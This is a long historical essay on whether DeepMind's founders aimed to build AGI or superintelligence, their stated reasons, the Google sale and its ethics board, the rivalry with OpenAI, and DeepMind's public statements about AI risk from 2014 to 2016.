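It is hard to say how early this practice began, because Ibrahim joined only in 2018 and Legg was speaking in 2023. But the ridicule Legg remembered fits the company's first years better than the years after AlphaGo. In his 2011 answers for LessWrong, Legg gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028, so he thought the people he was hiring might well see it.

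DeepMind would have had little reason to ask its programmers how they felt about AGI if it had wanted only to make games or shopping software. The questions probably also helped DeepMind keep AGI as its aim, since people who found the idea absurd were less likely to join or to get an offer. In 2023, an AGI discussion group that Legg had started had around 600 members, about a quarter of the staff.

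### The sale to Google

Larry Page told Hassabis that he could spend his career trying to build something like Google or use Google's resources to build AGI. Hassabis thought this "a pretty good argument". He told Mallaby that he decided to go to Google, get many computers, "and then I'll solve intelligence". According to the LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby, Facebook offered more money, but Hassabis turned it down because Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, couldn't see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing.

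These choices would be better evidence if we knew how badly DeepMind needed a buyer. Hodson writes that it had "plenty of cash on hand", while Mallaby writes that it had recently almost run out of money. Mallaby is probably right, since Hassabis talked to him and refused to talk to Hodson. If so, DeepMind almost had to sell to somebody. But Hassabis still refused the higher offer, which suggests that he cared about what the buyer would let him do.

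The terms of the sale seem to have covered AGI explicitly. A person familiar with the deal told Hodson that the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. The agreement, which senior barristers drafted, gave an ethics board control over DeepMind's core AGI technology, "whenever it may be created". A company has little reason to pay barristers to settle who will control a technology it doesn't seriously intend to build. However, nobody has published the agreement, and Hodson's source was anonymous.

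Hassabis continued to describe the mission in similar terms under Google. He wrote in *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation* (2019) that it had always been to answer the world's biggest questions by "understanding and recreating intelligence itself". Suleyman, the founder most involved in DeepMind's practical projects, said in Masters of Scale's *Empathy in AI* that it took "a little bit of naivete" to declare a mission of building AGI ethically and safely, apparently referring to DeepMind. He had left the company by then and had no obvious reason to protect its official history.

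### Games, shopping and hospitals

The best evidence against a single-minded pursuit of AGI comes from DeepMind's website, which had only one page before the sale. The company wrote there that it built "powerful general-purpose learning algorithms", as AFP's *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014) reported. *Google buys AI start-up for US$600+ million* (Collins, 2014) quoted the next line, "Our first commercial applications are in simulations, e-commerce and games". The page gave no details. A reader who knew nothing else about DeepMind could reasonably have thought it supplied software to online shops and games companies.

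The founders may have meant this at least half seriously. Hodson reports that Hassabis had sketched a business model in which DeepMind would design games to pay for its research. But in Blockworks' retelling of Mallaby, he had "no thought" of a product that might earn investors a return. The two accounts may both be true if the founders mentioned games when people asked about revenue, but nobody worked on them very hard. An earlier version of the website had named mobile social gaming as the first application. The proposed business changed between versions while the general-purpose algorithms stayed, which suggests that the founders cared more about the algorithms.

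"General-purpose" also describes AGI better than any of the products. A program that recommends shoes to shoppers only needs to be good at that task, but DeepMind was proposing to build a general method first and apply it to shopping afterwards. Still, the phrase does not prove that the founders wanted a machine as capable as a person.

After the sale, DeepMind began doing practical work in earnest. Suleyman set up DeepMind Health in February 2016 to work with British hospitals. Its main product, Streams, was meant to warn doctors when a patient was getting worse, and DeepMind was to earn a fee that depended on results. Other teams worked on Google's data centres, wind energy, phone batteries and app store. DeepMind said in 2016 that it had cut the energy used to cool Google's data centres by up to 40%, though some insiders told Hodson that the company exaggerated its claims about this work.

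None of this needed AGI. Hassabis could reply that it was an early version of the second step of his plan, using intelligence to solve other problems, but he could say that of almost any product, so the reply doesn't count for much. DeepMind's 2017 accounts are more informative. It charged other Alphabet companies £54 million for its services, about a quarter of the £200 million it spent on staff, and lost £282 million. Those results would have looked like failure in a company whose main purpose was to provide services, but they are unsurprising for a research laboratory that did some work for its owner.

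In November 2018 DeepMind announced that its health team would move to Google's new health division, which left DeepMind more purely a research laboratory. But Hodson describes the move as an annexation by Google that angered the health staff, so it reveals little about what DeepMind's founders wanted.

Suleyman came closest to contradicting the aim in public. According to Business Insider's *Google*, he stressed at a Bloomberg conference in 2015 that DeepMind's technology was there to improve Google's existing service. This was true of part of the work, but as a description of the whole company it is hard to reconcile with Hassabis's 2010 talk or the reported terms of the sale. Suleyman was speaking to a business audience at a time of public anxiety about AI, so he had reason to emphasize the most ordinary part of DeepMind's work.

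Current and former researchers at DeepMind and Google told Hodson they doubted that DeepMind's research could lead to AGI, partly because its programs relied on the clear scores that simulated worlds provide. Even the program that played *Breakout* would have failed if somebody had moved the paddle slightly higher on the screen. These were good objections to the method in 2019, but the founders could have sincerely aimed at AGI even if their method couldn't achieve it.

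### Whether DeepMind hid the aim

The founders were open about their aim, though they stated it more plainly to some audiences than to others. Hassabis announced it on a stage in San Francisco and discussed it in an interview that anyone could read.

| Date | Audience | How the founders or the company described the work |
|---|---|---|
| March 2010 | Oxford seminar | Insights for "artificial general intelligence" |
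| August 2010 | Singularity Summit | "Building AGI" |
| February 2012 | Readers of *Nature* | Contributions to "a general AI system" |
| January 2014 | Visitors to the website | "General-purpose learning algorithms" |
| 2015 | Business conference | Improvements to Google's existing service |
| 2017 | Neuroscientists | "Human-level general AI" |
| December 2019 | Readers of the company's blog | "Recreating intelligence itself" |

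The founders used the term AGI, or something close to it, with audiences that were scientific or already interested, and chose vaguer or more practical words for customers and the general public. Hassabis did not use "AGI" in his 2019 post, although he was writing about the company's long-term mission. Hodson reported the same year that DeepMind thought it had to be careful not to scare the public with the prospect of AGI, and that some researchers complained about the layers of approval needed to publish. Google DeepMind now names AGI openly on its website, probably because the idea no longer sounds eccentric and its competitors say they are building it too.

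Someone who looked up DeepMind in 2012 might also have missed two of Hassabis's early statements. The August 2010 interview did not mention the company, and neither did his description of himself in *Nature* in 2012 as a "neuroscientist, computer-game producer and chess master" at University College London.

Journalists had more reason to look into DeepMind by January 2014, when Google bought it. But ETCentric's *Deep Learning* (2014) called the company "somewhat secretive" and said it was "unclear what DeepMind does exactly". It described the purchase as a way for Google to acquire Hassabis's talent and repeated the line about games, e-commerce and simulations. DeepMind played down its aim, but the phrase about general-purpose algorithms was on the same page of its website as that line. Most reporters probably didn't realize that the phrase might be the important part, and few AI researchers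 would have encouraged them to take AGI seriously.

### Human-level AI or superintelligence

The evidence that DeepMind continuously aimed to build AGI is very strong. Two founders stated this aim publicly in 2010, Hassabis restated it in scientific journals in 2012 and 2017, and accounts of how DeepMind raised money, hired people and chose a buyer are consistent with it. There is less evidence for Suleyman, who left no comparable statement from the early years.

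The evidence that DeepMind aimed at superintelligence is weaker. In the texts from 2010 to 2017, Hassabis wrote and spoke of AGI, general AI and human-level AI. Legg used the word "superintelligence" more, and his thesis and Halloween lecture were about it. Even after the sale to Google, his Edge biography, *Shane Legg*, described him as working on "theoretical models of super intelligent machines". One founder's theoretical interest doesn't establish the company's goal, but it would be odd if the subject he and Hassabis first bonded over had played no part in their plans.

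Mallaby writes that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd" but imagined gathering elite scientists at a secluded research centre to bring about "safe superintelligence". The idea apparently came up in conversation from time to time. Dowd's account of the talk with Musk, in which Hassabis calls superintelligence the most important project in the world, also suggests that it was his goal. However, both Mallaby and Dowd were writing years later, and either could have used "superintelligence" where Hassabis had said "AGI".

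The plan also seems to require more than human-level ability. Hassabis told the *Observer* newspaper that he expected AGI to master cancer, climate change, energy, genomics, macroeconomics and financial systems. Human experts have worked on all of these for decades, so one machine that matched a good scientist would not solve them. Thousands of copies working day and night might make much faster progress, but together they would be close to a superintelligence. Hassabis probably did not distinguish sharply between human-level AI and superintelligence in 2010. He set out to build AGI and expected it to do things that people could not, which is enough to explain why he was thinking about superintelligent machines when he visited Musk two years later.

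## The reasons given for building general AI

In 2012 Hassabis was trying to build AGI while warning that machines more intelligent than people might destroy humanity. DeepMind's founders and the people around them have given three main reasons for building it anyway: it could solve problems that people have failed to solve, it could help people understand minds and the universe, and it would be safer if careful people built it first. The first two are reasons to want AGI eventually, but only the third explains why somebody who feared it would start work straight away. The third also had more influence on what DeepMind and its rivals did.

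### Solving everything else

DeepMind's original plan was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. Hassabis has called AGI a possible "meta-solution to any problem". The reasoning is roughly this:

1. Problems such as disease and climate change persist largely because people lack the intelligence to solve them.
2. People could put a machine with general intelligence to work on any of these problems.
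3. The good it did would outweigh the harm it might do.
4. So people should build one.

Hassabis gave a more personal version of his reasons at Stanford University in 2026, in a conversation published by McDowell (2026). He said that by "everything else" he had mainly meant science and medicine. He was interested in too many big questions to pursue them all in one lifetime, so he decided to build a tool that would help the experts in every field. He added that he would be much more worried about energy, climate and disease if he didn't expect something like AI to come along.

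The obvious objection to building general AI is that Hassabis's best-known scientific result came from a narrow system, AlphaFold. An average protein could fold into roughly 10³⁰⁰ shapes. AlphaFold learned from about 150,000 structures that biologists had determined by experiment, and within a year it had predicted the structures of 200 million proteins. Hassabis says that three million researchers use it. If a program that only predicts the shapes of proteins can do so much good, developers could build more programs like it instead of AGI.

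Hassabis partly answered this in an interview with Google executive James Manyika, published as Hassabis and Manyika (2026), *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*. Before trying current AI techniques on a problem, he checks whether it has a vast number of possible answers, a clear measure of success, and enough data or a good enough simulator to learn from. Protein folding had all three, but many problems don't. He thinks the hardest part of science is asking the right question, and nobody can write down in advance how to score a question.

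His suggested test for AGI is to train a system only on what people knew in 1910 and see whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He said no existing system could pass. He also thinks it is much harder to come up with a meaningful conjecture, such as the Riemann hypothesis in mathematics, than to solve a difficult problem someone else has posed. AlphaFold can't propose a conjecture, because its only output is the shape of a protein.

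AlphaFold also drew partly on DeepMind's work on general methods. AlphaGo had learned which moves were plausible and searched only among those, and AlphaFold narrowed down the possible shapes of a protein in a similar way. DeepMind started the project as soon as its team returned from the match against Lee Sedol. We therefore can't tell from AlphaFold what a company that had only studied proteins would have achieved. But AlphaFold shows that research on general methods can produce useful results long before anyone builds AGI. This is a good reason to do the research, but a weaker reason to build AGI.

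Some of the problems on Hassabis's list probably also persist for reasons other than a lack of intelligence. Hodson points out that what is good for the climate can be bad for an oil company's share price, and that reconciling the two means satisfying many people with conflicting motives. A highly intelligent machine might invent cheaper clean energy, which would help a great deal, but people would still have to agree on who pays for it.

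If AGI were delayed, people would die of diseases it might have cured. Hassabis seems willing to accept some delay despite this. He said at Stanford that in an ideal world AGI would have arrived perhaps ten years later, with specialised systems providing benefits in the meantime. He also complained that the field had too few successes like AlphaFold to show the public, and said it should stop talking about curing cancer and "actually cure cancer". So the argument from AGI's benefits, even as Hassabis makes it, supports building AGI at some point but not racing to build it.

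### Understanding minds and nature

Hassabis also wanted to know what intelligence is. He told the Stanford audience that "solve intelligence" had ideally included understanding it, and that AGI might then help people study consciousness, creativity and dreaming. The argument depends on the idea that people understand a thing better once they can build it. The human brain is the only known example of general intelligence, so scientists can't easily tell which of its features are necessary for intelligence and which are accidents of evolution. AGI would give them a second example to compare it with.

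He also hopes to learn about physics. He told Manyika that as a child he was "haunted" by questions about reality and consciousness, and he still wants to know what time and gravity are. He suspects that neural networks can learn the structure of most natural things, from cells to the orbits of planets, because that structure has been stable enough to survive. If ordinary computers can model much more of nature than physicists expected, he would count this as support for his conjecture that information is more fundamental than matter or energy. That inference seems to go well beyond the evidence. Google's video model Veo has learned a good deal from videos about how liquids flow, but a system can predict how water will move without revealing what water is made of.

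A more general objection is that building something isn't the same as understanding it. Hassabis relied on this point in 2010, in his example of the transistors and Excel. It also applies to trained neural networks. Developers choose the training method, but they don't write the billions of numbers it produces, and they often can't explain why the network behaves as it does. Hassabis admitted at Stanford that AI was progressing faster than people's understanding of it.

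One decent reply is that researchers can study an artificial network much more easily than a brain, because they can read every number in it, change one and run it again. Another is that building AI has already taught Hassabis something nobody would have learned from a brain scan. He was surprised by how much a system could learn about language from the internet alone, without acting in the world through a robot or a simulation. He now thinks language may be more closely tied to the physical world than linguists assumed, and that people's ratings of a model's answers supply some of the missing connection.

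None of this shows that the knowledge is worth the danger. If AGI had even a small chance of killing everyone, it could also end science, and most of the people bearing the risk would not be the scientists who wanted the answer. Curiosity is more convincing as an explanation of why researchers carry on. The LessWrong *Book review* quotes an exchange from Mallaby's biography between Bostrom and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Hinton expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people, so Bostrom asked why he was doing the research. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Hassabis has similarly, though more mildly, said that he would have found a way to work on AGI in a university or elsewhere even if DeepMind had failed.

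### Careful people first

Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator and wanted to beat DeepMind, made one of the clearest early statements of the third argument in a May 2015 email to Musk. He wrote that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", after the American project that built the atomic bomb, and Musk replied that this was probably worth a conversation. The exchange is in the Tom's Hardware article *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016*.

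Set out in full, the argument needs four premises:

1. Somebody will build AGI, whatever any one laboratory decides.
2. How safe it is will depend a good deal on who builds it first.
3. Our group would be more careful than the likely alternatives.
4. We have a reasonable chance of being first, and trying won't make everyone else much less careful.

People who make the argument tend to leave out the fourth premise. An obvious way to make it true is to put all the best researchers in one project with no serious rivals, which Bostrom and others call a singleton. Such a project could stop and check its work without a rival overtaking it.

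Hassabis has endorsed something like this himself, but the evidence is recent. At Stanford he said that if he could have "waved a magic wand", he would have built AGI in a research facility, perhaps like CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments run together. The best minds there would have criticised one another's ideas and tested each step. He also said that ten or fifteen years earlier he had been very worried about a race, as more companies and ambitious technology leaders came to see how important AI would be.

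Mallaby makes the stronger claim that Hassabis thought a singleton offered the best chance of safe AI. Mallaby also describes elite scientists at a secluded research centre, which he compares partly to the Manhattan Project. The difference from CERN matters because the Manhattan Project was secret and answered to one government, while CERN publishes its results and answers to many. By 2026 Hassabis also had a reason to prefer the gentler CERN comparison.

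An email from Musk gives Mallaby some support. In February 2016, six months after hearing DeepMind's plans at a meeting, Musk complained of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He was hostile to DeepMind by then, and he may have been describing a single machine more than a single project. But his complaint shows that the idea of one dominant AI was already associated with DeepMind, so Mallaby didn't invent it in hindsight.

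The third premise is doubtful because almost everyone believes it about themselves. Altman and Musk thought they would be more responsible than Google, and Hassabis presumably thought he would be more responsible than most people. According to the *Book review*, Hassabis also identifies strongly with Ender Wiggin, the boy in a science fiction novel whom the military trains to save humanity. Someone who has wanted a decisive role since childhood may not be the best judge of whether he should have it.

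The natural reply is that some developers are more careful than others, and if the careful ones all stay out of the field for fear of overrating themselves, only the careless will be left. This is a good reply, but it works only if the fourth premise is true. To use an invented figure, suppose that AGI from the existing developers would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe, and a careful laboratory is deciding whether to join them.

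| If the careful laboratory joins | Risk if it wins | Risk if a rival wins | Overall risk if it has a 30% chance of winning | Chance of winning it needs to reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody hurries | 10% | 20% | 17% | Any |
| Rivals hurry | 10% | 25% | 20.5% | More than 1 in 3 |
| Everyone hurries | 15% | 25% | 22% | More than 1 in 2 |

The overall risk is the average of the risk if the careful laboratory wins and the risk if its rivals win, weighted by each side's chance of winning. If nobody hurries, the careful laboratory reduces the danger just by taking part. But if its arrival makes everyone hurry, the world would have been safer without it unless it is more likely than not to win, even though it remains much more careful than its rivals.

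### The safeguards DeepMind tried to get

Hassabis decided that DeepMind could not afford the computers it wanted while staying independent, and he tried to protect the project by attaching conditions to the sale. The Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, with its ethics board, was meant to stop Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's most important technology. One person familiar with the deal told Hodson that the agreement was solid legal protection. According to the *Book review*, Suleyman pressed harder for the board than the other founders.

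Nobody has published the names of the board's members. Another of Hodson's sources said that all three founders sat on it, which would have made it a weaker check on DeepMind than on Google. That may be enough for someone who already trusts the founders. The reported terms concern AGI, and it is unclear whether they gave the board any say over the less capable systems that would come before it.

DeepMind's health work suggests how such arrangements could fare in practice. Suleyman set up an independent panel to review it, and one member, Mike Bracken, resigned in December 2017 because he thought the panel was mostly for show, according to people Hodson interviewed. Bracken had asked for the powers of a company director, and Suleyman had scoffed. DeepMind said it had no recollection of this. The panel's head, Julian Huppert, defended it, saying its members could speak openly. When Google took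 over the health team a year later, DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. Suleyman had promised in 2016 that patient data would never be linked to Google accounts or services. DeepMind said no contracts had yet moved and none would without the hospitals' consent, but the panel couldn't stop Google from reorganising its own company.

In August 2015 DeepMind's safety board met at SpaceX, where Hassabis had given Musk his warning three years earlier. This may or may not have been the ethics board in the agreement. Musk and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, attended the meeting, which ended without a result. Four months later Musk, Altman and others announced OpenAI, with Hoffman among its backers. According to Mallaby, Hassabis was angry because he had invited Musk and Hoffman in good faith and they "used what they had heard to double-cross him".

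Altman's email shows that he and Musk had discussed a rival to Google in May, three months before the meeting. Hassabis's anger is easier to understand given that Musk was already considering a competitor when he came to hear DeepMind's plans. It also means the meeting didn't give Musk the idea, and a more successful one might not have changed his mind. He had tried to buy DeepMind the year before and resented losing it to Google.

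From 2015, DeepMind's leaders also tried to win a separate board for the company, an effort code-named Project Mario. It failed when Google ended the talks in 2021, and two years later Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain. The attempt suggests that the founders didn't think the 2014 agreement was enough, since they would have had less reason to spend years negotiating for more if it had given them firm legal control of their technology.

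Hassabis might have avoided the problem by not selling. The *Book review* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic later raised enough money as independent companies, though with difficulty. This was much harder to foresee in January 2014, when DeepMind had nearly missed its payroll and Thiel had stopped investing. Independence probably would not have protected the project for long, either. OpenAI began as a non-profit, but within two years its leaders were discussing how to turn it into a business because they needed billions of dollars for computers.

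### The fear of DeepMind at OpenAI

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI brought out emails that show how OpenAI's founders talked about DeepMind in private. OpenAI (2024) published some of them in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, a post written to discredit Musk's case. The court released others, and PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* collects many of these.

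| Date | Writer | About DeepMind or Hassabis |
|---|---|---|
| February 2016 | Musk | DeepMind is causing him "extreme mental stress" |
| February 2016 | Musk | The chance that it creates a "deep mind" probably passes 10% within two or three years |
| September 2017 | Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, co-founders of OpenAI | They share Musk's worry that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship" |
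| January 2018 | Musk | OpenAI is on a path of "certain failure relative to Google" |
| February 2018 | Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between for Musk and OpenAI | A good future is very unlikely unless someone slows Hassabis down |
| December 2018 | Musk | "Unfortunately, humanity's future is in the hands of Demis" |

The fear affected what OpenAI did. In the email about his stress, Musk told Altman and Brockman to do whatever it took to hire the best people, or DeepMind would beat them. The most important recruit was Sutskever, whom Musk's side hired away from Google. Musk said in pretrial testimony that Google co-founder Page and Hassabis had both tried hard to keep Sutskever, and that the hire ended his friendship with Page. Zilis called slowing Hassabis down the only clearly good action she could see. Musk doubted he could do it meaningfully and suggested talking by phone, so it is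 unclear what, if anything, they had in mind.

Fear of DeepMind also figured in the dispute over who should control OpenAI. During talks in 2017 about making it a business, Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company". By OpenAI's account, he said on a call that he didn't care about the shares for himself but needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. Sutskever and Brockman refused, telling him that if the aim was to avoid a dictatorship by Hassabis, it made no sense to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator. The phrase "AGI dictatorship" is Sutskever and Brockman's, describing Musk's fear and their own, though Tom's Hardware attributes it to Musk.

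Musk and his colleagues had founded OpenAI because they didn't trust one man with AGI. Within two years they didn't trust each other with it either, which was a serious problem for the idea of a counterweight. In January 2018, Brockman replied to Musk, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and said OpenAI wasn't willing to destroy the world in a race. In the same email he proposed custom chips, a massive data centre and 900 staff by the end of 2020, up from about 40 at the start of 2017. A company in a race would make much the same plans, even if OpenAI sincerely wanted to avoid one.

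The emails are good evidence that their writers feared Hassabis, but they contain little about anything he had done, so they are poor evidence that he deserved it. In Mallaby's account, Musk's proof that Hassabis was an evil genius was that Hassabis had once worked on a computer game called *Evil Genius*. A frightening rival also helps people recruit engineers and raise money, and Musk may have exaggerated the danger to get more control. But most of the writers were emailing colleagues privately, years before the lawsuit, so they probably meant much of what they wrote.

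Musk gave a somewhat different explanation at the trial. According to Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, he testified on 28 April 2026 that his fears had crystallised in 2015, when Page predicted that AI would bring utopia and called him a "specieist" for worrying about people. In this account, Page's attitude worried Musk more than Hassabis's ambitions did. The two explanations are compatible, since Page's company owned DeepMind, and someone who thought Page didn't mind machines replacing people would have worried about any AGI that Google controlled.

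OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, implied in his questions before the jury that Musk became more concerned about safety whenever somebody else was in charge, Axios reported. Musk had told the court that safety depended on keeping AI away from people trying to make money from it, but he acknowledged that his own company, xAI, was for profit. The emails fit Savitt's suggestion fairly well, though Musk had also warned about AI in public in 2014, when he still owned shares in a company that built it.

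The jury rejected Musk's claims on 18 May after two hours of deliberation. The nine jurors found that he had missed a three-year deadline for suing and didn't rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its non-profit mission (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). Their role was advisory, but the judge accepted the verdict (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026) and said there was substantial evidence for it (Fortune, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI*, 2026). Musk called it a "terrible precedent" and vowed to appeal (PBS, *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). The verdict therefore doesn't establish why he helped to found OpenAI or whether he was right to fear DeepMind.

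### Whether the argument started the race

On one reading, the careful-developer argument produced the race it was supposed to prevent. Hassabis told Musk that AI was dangerous, and Musk came to think it too dangerous to leave to Hassabis and Google. He helped found OpenAI, which released ChatGPT in November 2022. About five months later, Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime", and said that OpenAI and its partner Microsoft had "parked the tanks on the lawn". Musk, who had fallen out with OpenAI, started xAI in 2023, again citing safety.

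This outcome follows naturally from the argument. Anyone who accepts the argument and trusts himself more than he trusts the leading laboratory has a reason to start another. The argument can lead to a single project only if everyone agrees on who the careful people are, and the founders of OpenAI couldn't agree on that among themselves.

On the other reading, a race would have come anyway because AI was going to be valuable. Facebook tried to buy DeepMind before OpenAI existed, and Google had a second AI laboratory of its own. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that his company followed DeepMind in those years because neural networks seemed likely to produce breakthroughs in fields such as translation, and it wanted to take part. These companies had reasons to pursue AI whether or not anyone feared Hassabis. In 2017 Sutskever argued to his colleagues that the basic ideas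 behind neural networks were old and had only needed modern hardware. If he was right, several groups would probably have made rapid progress once the chips were fast enough.

Hassabis gives a version of this explanation. He told the Stanford audience that chatbots had ended his hope of a slower path, because they turned AI into a commercial product that companies could improve by spending more on it. Developers were now in a "prisoners' dilemma". A company that takes longer to make its system safe loses customers to one that doesn't, so each is tempted to hurry even if all of them would prefer to go slowly. Rivalry between the United States and China makes this worse. The explanation is convenient for Hassabis because it makes the race nobody's fault in particular, but it could still be right.

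According to the *Book review*, Mallaby also leans towards thinking a race was inevitable. The reviewer is unconvinced, partly because countries have agreed to limit nuclear weapons despite being more hostile to each other than the United States and China are now. The reviewer also thinks Altman and Musk set off the race for reasons that had nothing to do with China. This seems right about 2015, though in July 2017 Musk sent his colleagues an article about China's plans for AI and suggested the plans might be a reason to change course.

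The release of ChatGPT can support either side. Leading companies had been fairly cautious about releasing new models, and in Mallaby's account OpenAI hurried because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release something similar. The timing therefore looks accidental. But Anthropic really had built a similar product, so another company would probably have released a popular chatbot before long.

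Some kind of race was very likely once language models could make money. Fear of DeepMind probably brought it forward by a few years, because OpenAI grew out of that fear and later released the product that ended the period of caution. Around 2019, DeepMind had also underestimated how much AI would improve just by getting bigger, so without a competitor it might have taken longer to reach the same point. A few more years would have been valuable, and Hassabis's own ideal was a delay of about ten years.

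The claim that AGI was coming anyway was weakest in 2010, when DeepMind's founders most needed it. Few other companies were trying to build AGI, the idea puzzled most investors, and most researchers thought it absurd. The founders could reasonably have replied that computers were getting faster every year and somebody would eventually try. By 2023 several rich companies were trying to build AGI, partly because DeepMind had shown them how much was possible.

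## What DeepMind said to calm public fears

In October 2014 Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat", as Benson (2014) reported in *Elon Musk thinks robots could turn on us in the next five years*. Over the next two years the founders of DeepMind, which Google then owned, repeatedly responded to such fears, usually by saying that general AI was decades away and sometimes by saying that people would remain in control of it. None of them is known to have said in those years that DeepMind's systems were safe because they were narrow.

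### The statements of 2014 to 2016

Late in 2014 Hassabis told the magazine *Technology Review* that he hoped to build "AI scientists", which would propose and test hypotheses about disease. He said that people at Google needed to be "cognizant", apparently of the risks. DeepMind was still playing Atari games, he said, but it was "on the first rungs of the ladder". International Business Times' *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis aims to create 'artificial intelligence scientists'* repeated the remark, which is only partly reassuring because he expected DeepMind to make further progress.

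The founders' fullest statement was *General Purpose Learning Machines* (Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman, 2015), an essay for the website Edge, which had asked contributors for their thoughts on machines that think. The founders wrote that everyone should think "very seriously" about AI safety, but that some people had become too optimistic and that Hollywood's doomsday images were spreading through the media. They said human-level AI was not just around the corner. The remaining problems would take "a generation of talented researchers", which would give the field "some time to come to grips with" questions of safety and ethics.

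This essay is the best guide to DeepMind's public position because all three founders signed it and no journalist chose the quotations. The founders told both enthusiasts and frightened people that human-level AI was a long way off, but they didn't say it would be harmless when it came.

At a news conference in early 2015, apparently about the Atari programs, Hassabis said DeepMind was "many, many decades away" from "any kind of technology that we need to worry about", according to TweakTown's *Google AI expert believes humans safe from AI dangers*. He added that it was good to start the conversation now, since people could use any powerful technology for good or bad.

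Suleyman was blunter at a Bloomberg conference in London, probably on Friday 5 June 2015. He said that existential risk had become "a real distraction from the core ethics and safety issues", according to a *Wall Street Journal* article by Amir Mizroch that survives in Madan's blog entry *Google on Artificial-Intelligence Panic* (2015). Suleyman described AI as "a hugely powerful tool that we control and that we direct", and said people would limit its capabilities as they do with washing machines and tractors. Business Insider reported that he also spent several minutes on slides of impending natural disasters, which he thought people should worry about instead.

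Mizroch's article makes Suleyman sound even more dismissive than he was. It opens by reporting that Google's researchers think anyone who talks about AI destroying humanity is being "preposterous". But in the full quotation further down, Suleyman calls it "preposterous" to spend time now on "consciousness and robot rights", a different subject.

Hassabis returned to the theme on 4 November 2015, in a lecture at the British Museum. An audience member asked about Stephen Hawking, who had told the BBC that AI "could spell the end of the human race". *Will smart machines out-create us?* (Bell, 2015) reports that Hassabis said he had talked to Hawking at length and thought Hawking was "quite reassured" by DeepMind's specific approach. Hawking's own account of their conversation might have been different. Hassabis also said that human-level general AI was "many decades away" and that today's problems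 were "much more prosaic", and he repeated that the debate should start now.

In 2016 the reassurances came from Suleyman. In October he told a technology conference in San Francisco that Google always kept "a human in the loop" and that "Humans remain the ultimate controller of the systems", as Vanian (2016) reported in *Google Artificial Intelligence Guru Says A.I. Won't Kill Jobs*. He also used the phrase "many decades" there, but about machines replacing workers on a large scale, not about AGI. He discussed general AI on 5 December at the Disrupt conference in London. Android Authority's *DeepMind CEO: General AI is still decades away* (2016), which mistakenly gave him Hassabis's title, quoted him as saying that "20 years out or decades" meant so far off that "we can't really measure it".

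| Date | Speaker | Wording | Main ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Hassabis | "still playing Atari", but "on the first rungs of the ladder" | Weakness of present systems |
| 2015 | All three founders | Not "just around the corner"; "a generation" of work | Distance in time |
| Early 2015 | Hassabis | "many, many decades away" | Distance in time |
| June 2015 | Suleyman | "a real distraction"; a tool "that we control" | Human control |
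| November 2015 | Hassabis | "many decades away" | Distance in time |
| October 2016 | Suleyman | "a human in the loop" | Human control |
| December 2016 | Suleyman | So far out that "we can't really measure it" | Distance in time |

In four of the seven statements, the main reassurance is that any danger was far off. In two it is that people control the technology, and in one it is that the systems of the day could do little. None relies on the systems being limited to particular tasks, though two come close. A company that is "still playing Atari" has systems that only play games, but Hassabis used the phrase to show how early a stage DeepMind had reached. A washing machine is safe partly because all it can do is wash, but Suleyman's point was that people decide what their tools can do.

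Outsiders could not check the claim about control. Google had an ethics board for DeepMind's work, but in June 2015 Suleyman wouldn't name its members or describe its powers. He said he had complained to Larry Page about the secrecy, and that "Fundamentally we remain a corporation". Mizroch wrote that only three or four people at DeepMind, which had around 140 researchers, were "focused on" the ethics questions, which may mean they worked on them full-time or nearly so. In October 2016 Suleyman said Google had techniques for deploying AI safely but didn't say what they were. When an interviewer pressed him about the board that December, he relied on the claim that the risks it was meant for were still decades away.

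### Who used the word "narrow"

A complete argument from narrowness would run like this:

1. Today's AI systems are narrow.
2. Narrow systems cannot threaten humanity.
3. General systems are decades away.
4. So alarm about AI is premature.

The founders often asserted the third premise and part of the fourth, but they left out the second. The word "narrow" in coverage of DeepMind usually came from someone else. Time's *DeepMind's CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He's Urging Caution* (2023) includes the sentence "Today's AI is narrow, brittle, and often not very intelligent at all." The journalist wrote it, but it is easy to mistake for Hassabis's view because it comes between two descriptions of his beliefs. In 2016, Android Authority's reporter wrote that machine learning would keep to "specific problems" for the immediate future. This paraphrased a talk by Suleyman, whose own words may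 have been different.

Hassabis did use the term at the British Museum, but to describe other people's work. He gave Siri and self-driving cars as examples, and said that Deep Blue was useless even at noughts and crosses. He said DeepMind was interested in "artificial general intelligence, the idea of a general learning system". He was telling the audience that DeepMind was trying to get away from narrow AI, so it would have been strange to reassure them in the same talk that its systems were narrow. The founders had also called their Edge essay "General Purpose Learning Machines", which would have been an odd title if they wanted readers to think of DeepMind's systems as narrow.

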